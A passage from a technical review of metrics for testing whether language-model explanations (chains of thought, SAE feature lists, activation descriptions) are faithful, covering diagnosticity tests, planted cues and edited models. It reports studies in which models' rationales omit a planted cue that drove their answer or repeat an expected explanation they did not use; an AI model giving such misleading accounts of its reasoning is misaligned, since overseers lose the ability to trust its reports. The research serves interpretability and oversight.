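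Wang and colleagues also compared Δp with older measures of chains of thought for Llama on LogiQA. The correlations were about 0.10 with tests that alter the chain, 0.25 with a test that makes the model unlearn a reasoning step, and 0.30 with a test that compares the chain with traced computations. They regard these measures as complementary. The low correlations fit Parcalabescu and Frank's finding that tests with the same purpose often disagree.

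### Four sources of disagreement

When a rationale doesn't match the internal evidence, it is tempting to blame the rationale. Suppose it says "The service was slow", while the feature explanation lists "length of time" and "contrast". Neither label mentions service, and there are four possible reasons:

- The rationale is wrong. The classifier reacted to *though* and ignored the wait.
- The feature label is wrong. The feature called "length of time" actually responds to slow service.
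- The features miss part of the computation. The SAE's error term or another layer carries the complaint.
- The explanations describe different levels. The model uses "length of time" to work out that the service was slow, so both are right.

Three further measurements can separate these cases. The tester first changes "an hour" to "five minutes" in the review and measures the effect on the label, as in the tests of concept effects. The tester then reruns the edited review with the named features set back to their strengths in the original review. If the original label returns, the features carry the effect of slow service. The tester also checks the labels on other texts.

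| Source of disagreement | Effect of changing the wait | Setting the features back | Labels on other texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rationale | Little or none | Little to restore | Fit |
| Wrong label | Large | Restores the label | Don't fit |
| Missing features | Large | Restores little | Fit |
| Different levels | Large | Restores the label | Fit |

Suppose the edit lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.20. If restoring the features raises it to 0.85, they account for 0.65 of the 0.75 drop, or 87%. If it rises only to 0.30, they account for 13%, and something missing from the explanation accounts for the rest. The tester can then look for the missing part by restoring the error term or examining other layers.

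Real cases will be less clear-cut because two of the causes can occur together, and a second complaint in the review could hide the effect of the edit. Setting features to their old strengths while the model processes a new text may also create an unnatural state, as ablation can.

These measurements would change how to read some published results. In Bhan and colleagues' study, models named the right bridge object in the rationale for 15–20% of correctly answered questions, but the object didn't appear in the readings. They call this the "explainer parrot" case, in which the model repeats an expected explanation without having reasoned that way. Patchscopes could also have missed the name, or the model could have represented it in a layer they didn't read. They acknowledge that the categories depend on how well the interpreter can decode the activations. One way to estimate the miss rate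 is to ask for the bridge object directly, with a question such as "Who directed *Persona*?", and keep the cases that the model answers correctly. If names like Bergman are often missing from the readings even in those cases, many of the rationales classed as parroting may have been accurate.

In the folk art example, the feature and the chain of thought probably describe the model at different levels. A feature for translated exam text could well help the model process the question, but a reader who wants to know why the model chose an answer wouldn't expect the chain of thought to mention it.

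## Testing whether the metrics detect false or empty explanations

When faithfulness metrics disagree, the scores alone don't show which metric to trust. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example with four attributions for one film review. LIME ranked first by the share of words that must be deleted before the label changes, but last by sufficiency. Choosing between such metrics requires testing them on explanations whose faithfulness is already known.

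### Diagnosticity

Chan and colleagues call a metric's success rate in such a trial its diagnosticity:

D(F) = P(F scores u above v | u is more faithful than v)

Here F is the metric, and u and v are two explanations of the same prediction. A metric that ranks the better explanation higher in 76 of 100 pairs has a diagnosticity of 0.76.

Building the pairs requires knowing which explanation is more faithful, which is what the metric is supposed to measure. Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by pairing an attribution from LIME, gradients or a similar method with an empty explanation that gives every word a random importance score. If the random explanation is more faithful in less than a fraction ε of the pairs, the estimated diagnosticity is off by less than ε.

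For BERT, comprehensiveness had an average diagnosticity of 77% and sufficiency 74%. A third metric, based on whether deleting the top word changes the label, reached only 8%. Deleting one word seldom changes the label, so this metric usually gave both explanations the same score, which counts as a failure.

Comprehensiveness had an advantage here because some of the "faithful" attributions came from deleting words and recording the change in probability, which is nearly what comprehensiveness measures. The test is also easy, since a metric only has to distinguish these attributions from random scores. A metric could pass and still fail to distinguish a good explanation from a slightly worse one, or a model that recognises deletions could game it.

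### Pairs made by editing a model

Random importance scores at least look like an attribution, but a random string of words doesn't look like a rationale. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, therefore change the model. They give one copy the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher and another the false fact that she is a lawyer. Both copies should deny that she is a singer, for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. They call the resulting measure Causal Diagnosticity:

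D(F) = share of pairs for which F(own explanation) > F(other copy's explanation)

with both explanations scored on the same copy. The method covers four tasks:

- **Fact checking** uses questions like the one about Rihanna.
- **Analogy** asks, for example, which country completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to". One copy has some false capitals, so it can only rely on Paris being a city in France.
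- **Object counting** asks how many of *countertop*, *grape* and *kiwifruit* are fruits. A copy that classes countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture still answers two.
- **Multi-hop reasoning** changes one fact in a chain. Genghis Khan might have seven or eleven children instead of sixteen, which is still more than Julius Caesar's three.

In the main experiments, the edit consisted of stating the new fact in the prompt, and the explanations were texts composed to fit each edit, not texts the models wrote. Most of the seven metrics have appeared in earlier sections. Early Answering is new. It cuts off a third of the chain of thought and measures how much the prediction changes. The first number in each cell is for Qwen2.5-7B and the second for Gemma-2-9B:

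| Metric | Fact checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Early Answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
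| Adding mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that all the metrics often do no better than chance (0.50), and that developers of new metrics should test diagnosticity first. Paraphrasing was the most reliable metric, scoring above 0.50 in all eight cases, but significantly so in only five. No metric was significantly better than chance on multi-hop reasoning.

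A score of zero can result from ties alone, so the zeros do not show that a metric rated the false explanation as more faithful. If a metric ties on 90 of 100 pairs, is right on 8 and wrong on 2, its diagnosticity is 0.08, although it was right on 80% of the pairs it decided. A coin toss never ties, so 0.50 is the wrong baseline for metrics with yes-or-no results. When Zaman and Srivastava measured changes in probability instead of changes in the answer, the filler-token score for Qwen on fact checking rose from 0.008 to 0.824. Much of that rise comes from breaking ties, since random numbers would have scored about 0.50.

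Ties on simulatability were almost certain in this design, because the simulator had to predict the answer to the original question and both explanations imply that Rihanna is not a singer. Asking the simulator whether the model thinks she is a researcher would have distinguished the two explanations. The low scores are therefore little evidence about simulation tests that use counterfactual questions.

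The high scores also drop when the test setup changes. When Zaman and Srivastava edited Qwen's parameters with MEMIT instead of adding facts to the prompt, fact-checking scores fell from 0.82 to 0.46 for filler tokens and from 0.75 to 0.48 for Early Answering. They report a correlation of 0.91 between the two sets of fact-checking scores, but it results from two metrics, simulatability and counterfactual edits, that are near zero in both sets. Without them, the correlation is about −0.37. Filler tokens also scored only 0.48 on explanations that Qwen wrote itself.

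Some of the pairs may have the wrong explanation labeled as faithful. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other. It nearly always did on fact checking, but it did so in fewer than half of the analogy pairs, perhaps because the edits contradicted well-known capitals. CC-SHAP's scores on the analogy task, 0.94 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, don't show whether the metric succeeded or failed if nobody knows which explanations were faithful.

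### Pairs for feature explanations

Causal Diagnosticity covers only natural-language explanations, but the same construction could work for internal features. A tester could train one copy of the restaurant classifier on data in which waiting times determine the label, and another on data in which the word *nobody* determines it. Both copies would label the review about the soup negative. The tester could then edit the reviews to check whether the training had worked. Shortening the wait should change the first copy's label but not the second's.

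These pairs would test different parts of a feature explanation of the first copy:

| Type of pair | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation | What the metric has to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cause | "Complaint about delay" | A feature for *nobody* that is active but has no influence | The feature's effect on the output |
| Wrong label | "Complaint about delay" | The same feature, labelled "mention of food" | The words of the label |
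| Empty explanation | "Complaint about delay" | "Restaurant review", a feature active in every review | A comparison with positive reviews |

An ablation metric would give both explanations in every pair of the second type the same score, because it doesn't use labels. In pairs of the first type, the false feature has to be active, because ablating an inactive feature changes nothing and even a crude metric would reject it. The empty explanations should also include the class-naming baseline from the simulation tests.

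The SAE can also bias the comparison. If the edit is only a sentence in the prompt, both copies have the same parameters and can share an SAE, but the sentence will activate features of its own. If the edit is made by training, it changes the activations, so an SAE made for the original classifier may reconstruct one copy better than the other. The metric might then give a higher score to whichever explanation came from the better reconstruction.

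A metric meant to compare explanation types also needs to be tested on mixed pairs, some with a faithful rationale and a false feature list, and some with the reverse. A metric that always scores features higher would get 1.0 on the pairs with faithful features and 0 on the pairs with faithful rationales. Its average of 0.50 would look like guessing rather than a consistent bias, so the two results have to be reported separately. Neither Chan and colleagues nor Zaman and Srivastava tested mixed pairs.

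### The deciding run and the explaining run

Planting a cause in the prompt gives testers a known cause to look for inside the model. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) put a sentence before multiple-choice questions saying that a domain expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was correct. Over 2,116 questions, this cue made three models choose the named option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Their explanations attributed the answer to the expert in 1.75% of cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 0.43% for Llama-3.2-3B and 6.43% for Qwen3-8B.

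Eftekharizadeh separates answering from explaining. In the first run, the model reads the question and answers it. In the second, it reads the question and the answer and continues the text "Why did you choose (X)? Because". The cue clearly influences the first run. If the explanation doesn't mention the cue, the model may not have used it in the second run, or may have used it without naming it. The text is the same in both cases, so only measurements inside the model can distinguish them.

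Researchers commonly offer three kinds of evidence that a run uses some piece of information. Eftekharizadeh pairs each with a control that could refute the claim:

| Evidence | How it could arise anyway | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the cue's effect | These components matter for writing any text | Random components of the same kind from the same layers |
| Copying activations from the deciding run changes the explaining run | Any foreign activation would change it | Activations from a run in which the expert favours another option |
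| A direction in the activations reveals the cued option, and editing it has an effect | The fitting procedure finds an influential direction whatever the labels are | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels |

All three claims failed in the three main models. The component test's signal was too weak to meet the threshold set in advance. Copying activations changed the explaining run by 0.194 with the original cue and by 0.189 with a different one, so almost none of the change depended on what the expert had said.

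The third test came closest to succeeding. Eftekharizadeh measures each edit's effect, Δ, on the probabilities of the explanation's next word, as a fraction of the effect of actually changing the cue. The quantity of interest is

specificity = Δ(cue direction) − Δ(control direction)

In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted direction accounted for about 95% of the variation between cues in activations not used to fit it. Erasing this direction had an effect of 0.0028, clearly larger than the effect of erasing random directions matched to the typical spread of the activations. But erasing directions fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect. The remainder is roughly a thousandth of the effect of changing the cue.

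Most ablation studies of SAE features use controls similar to the one this result passed. Hoang and colleagues, for example, matched their random features by frequency and strength. A stricter control would be to shuffle the text labels, reselect features by the same procedure, and ablate those features.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the test when the edit replaced the cue direction's value with its value under another cue. But the edits along the cue direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled directions and twelve times as large as those along the random ones, which could explain their larger effect. Changing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer being explained, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

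When a control fails, Eftekharizadeh concludes only "not established", because the explaining run could use the cue by a route that the test didn't cover. One obvious route is rereading the prompt, since the edits changed one position in one layer and left the expert's sentence in the prompt.

### Explanations that omit the planted cause

A simpler test, and the usual one, plants a cause and fails any rationale that doesn't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that this confuses an incomplete explanation with a false one. They gave three small models a hint in the form of a Stanford professor's opinion, a piece of metadata or black squares beside an option. When the hint changed the answer, this test classed at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful.

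They then measured how much of a hint's effect passes through a chain that doesn't mention it:

indirect effect = p(hinted answer | original question, chain written with the hint) − p(hinted answer | original question, original chain)

If the two probabilities are 0.40 and 0.10, the chain alone raises the probability by 0.30, even with the hint removed from the question. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three datasets. The chains therefore helped produce the answer, even if they gave a misleading account of where the argument came from.

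Zaman and Srivastava also point out that many of the failed chains, up to 60% in one setting, pass the filler-token test. This is weak support because the yes-or-no version of that test had a diagnosticity of 0.05 or less in their own benchmark, though they have since changed the filler text.

Sampling more chains often produced one that mentioned the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B mentioned it in at least one of 16 chains in nearly 90% of cases. If each chain had the same independent chance of mentioning the hint, a 13% chance would be enough to reach that figure, so someone who read only one chain would usually not learn about the hint. Sampling more chains hardly helped for the metadata and black-square hints. The exact rates are uncertain because the language model that looked for mentions found only 31% of those that people had marked.

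Feature lists would have the same problem. A list of 50 features is much more likely than a list of two to include one for "expert opinion", just as 16 chains are more likely than one to mention the professor. A comparison based on whether explanations name a planted cause would need to limit the length of both kinds of explanation.

### Descriptions that need only the input

Methods such as Patchscopes have a language model describe activations without using features. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) asked whether such descriptions contain anything the describing model couldn't have worked out from the input text.

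They tested Patchscopes and LIT, a method that trains a model to answer questions about the activations of all the tokens. The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For the control, they gave an untrained copy of the describing model the input text and the question, without any activations. The table shows average accuracy:

| Method | What the describing model receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
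|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | Activations of all tokens | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | One activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input-only control | The text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the control on average, though LIT did better on some tasks. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. This approach matched LIT on about half the tasks, so LIT may also be recovering the words "United States" from the activations and supplying "dollar" from what it learned in training.

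To test this, the researchers trained the target model on invented people, whose favourite foods, sports and so on the describing model couldn't know. When the countries of origin fitted the names, LIT got 72% of the countries right and the input-only control got 36%. When they shuffled the facts among the people, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. Given activations from the model trained on the shuffled facts, the describing model produced answers that matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, which suggests that it was guessing from the names. When both names and facts were entirely made up, every method scored zero.

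In the reverse experiment, which is even more damaging, Li and colleagues taught made-up facts to the describing model and took the activations from a model that had never seen them. LIT still gave the made-up answers in 12–45% of cases, depending on the question, and Patchscopes did so in 24–50%. Lucky guesses account for some of this, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the made-up answers can only have come from the describing model.

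This casts doubt on some of the internal evidence used to grade rationales. Bhan and colleagues used Patchscopes to look for intermediate answers such as Ingmar Bergman. But the activation may have encoded only the film *Persona*, and the describing run may have supplied the director's name.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) show that describing models can report information from activations that is missing from both the prompt and their own knowledge. They trained describing models on about a million examples from several tasks, then tested them on activations from models that had learned facts about invented people. The prompt contained only a person's name. Accuracy rose from about 5% without this training to about 14% for the open models, and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The describing models had never learned these facts, so at least some of the information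 came from the activations. Most answers were still wrong, however, and Karvonen and colleagues note that their models often answer with little basis.

Any comparison that includes descriptions of activations therefore needs a competitor that receives the same input, answer and question but no activations. For the restaurant review, a model could read the text and the label "negative" and guess why the classifier chose it. The relevant score is

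excess = score(description from activations) − score(description from text and label)

A list of SAE features needs the same baseline, because anyone could guess "complaint about delay" from reading the review. A rationale needs this baseline too, and the explanations that Mayne and colleagues took from other models come close to providing it.

The test cases must also make it possible for a reading of the activations to score higher than a guess from the text alone. If a classifier reacts to complaints as any reader would, the text-only guess will be right, and even a perfect reading of the activations can't improve on it. Li and colleagues suggest using inputs that the describing model and the model being described answer differently. If the describing model changes its answer when it receives the activations, they probably contain information about the other model that it is using.

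### From planted causes to ordinary decisions

The expert's opinion is a strong cause, contained in one sentence at a known place in the prompt. Eftekharizadeh notes that a bias acquired in training may be weaker, spread over more components and tied to no particular words. For instance, a restaurant classifier might lean slightly towards "negative" for informal writing. A metric that detects the expert's influence could easily miss such a bias.

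Results from one planted cause may not apply to another. Models often mentioned the professor's opinion if given enough attempts but rarely mentioned black squares, and the ratio of indirect to direct effect was higher for the black squares than for the metadata. A metric could therefore pass a validation study that uses one type of cue and fail on another type.

Edited models have a different weakness, which is that an edit adds a reason without necessarily removing the old one. A model told that Rihanna is a researcher still has everything it learned about her songs, and may answer "no" because the prompt contradicts her being a singer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is then only partly right. When the edit is a sentence in the prompt, a metric might also succeed by checking whether the explanation repeats that sentence, which wouldn't help with an ordinary question.

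Both methods establish one cause and leave the others unknown. An explanation could name the expert correctly, invent three other reasons, and still pass a test for the planted cause. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, the model also had to explain the cued option even when it would have chosen another answer despite the cue, which is a kind of explanation people don't ordinarily request.

Failure on these tests is still informative if the edit or cue demonstrably worked. If a metric can't recognise a strong, isolated and known cause, there is little reason to trust it when the causes are weak, mixed and unknown. Passing is less informative, but testers could learn more from it by weakening the cause in steps and reporting where the metric stops preferring the right explanation. For example, they could train copies of a classifier in which *nobody* determines the label in 100%, 80% or 60% of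 the reviews that contain it.
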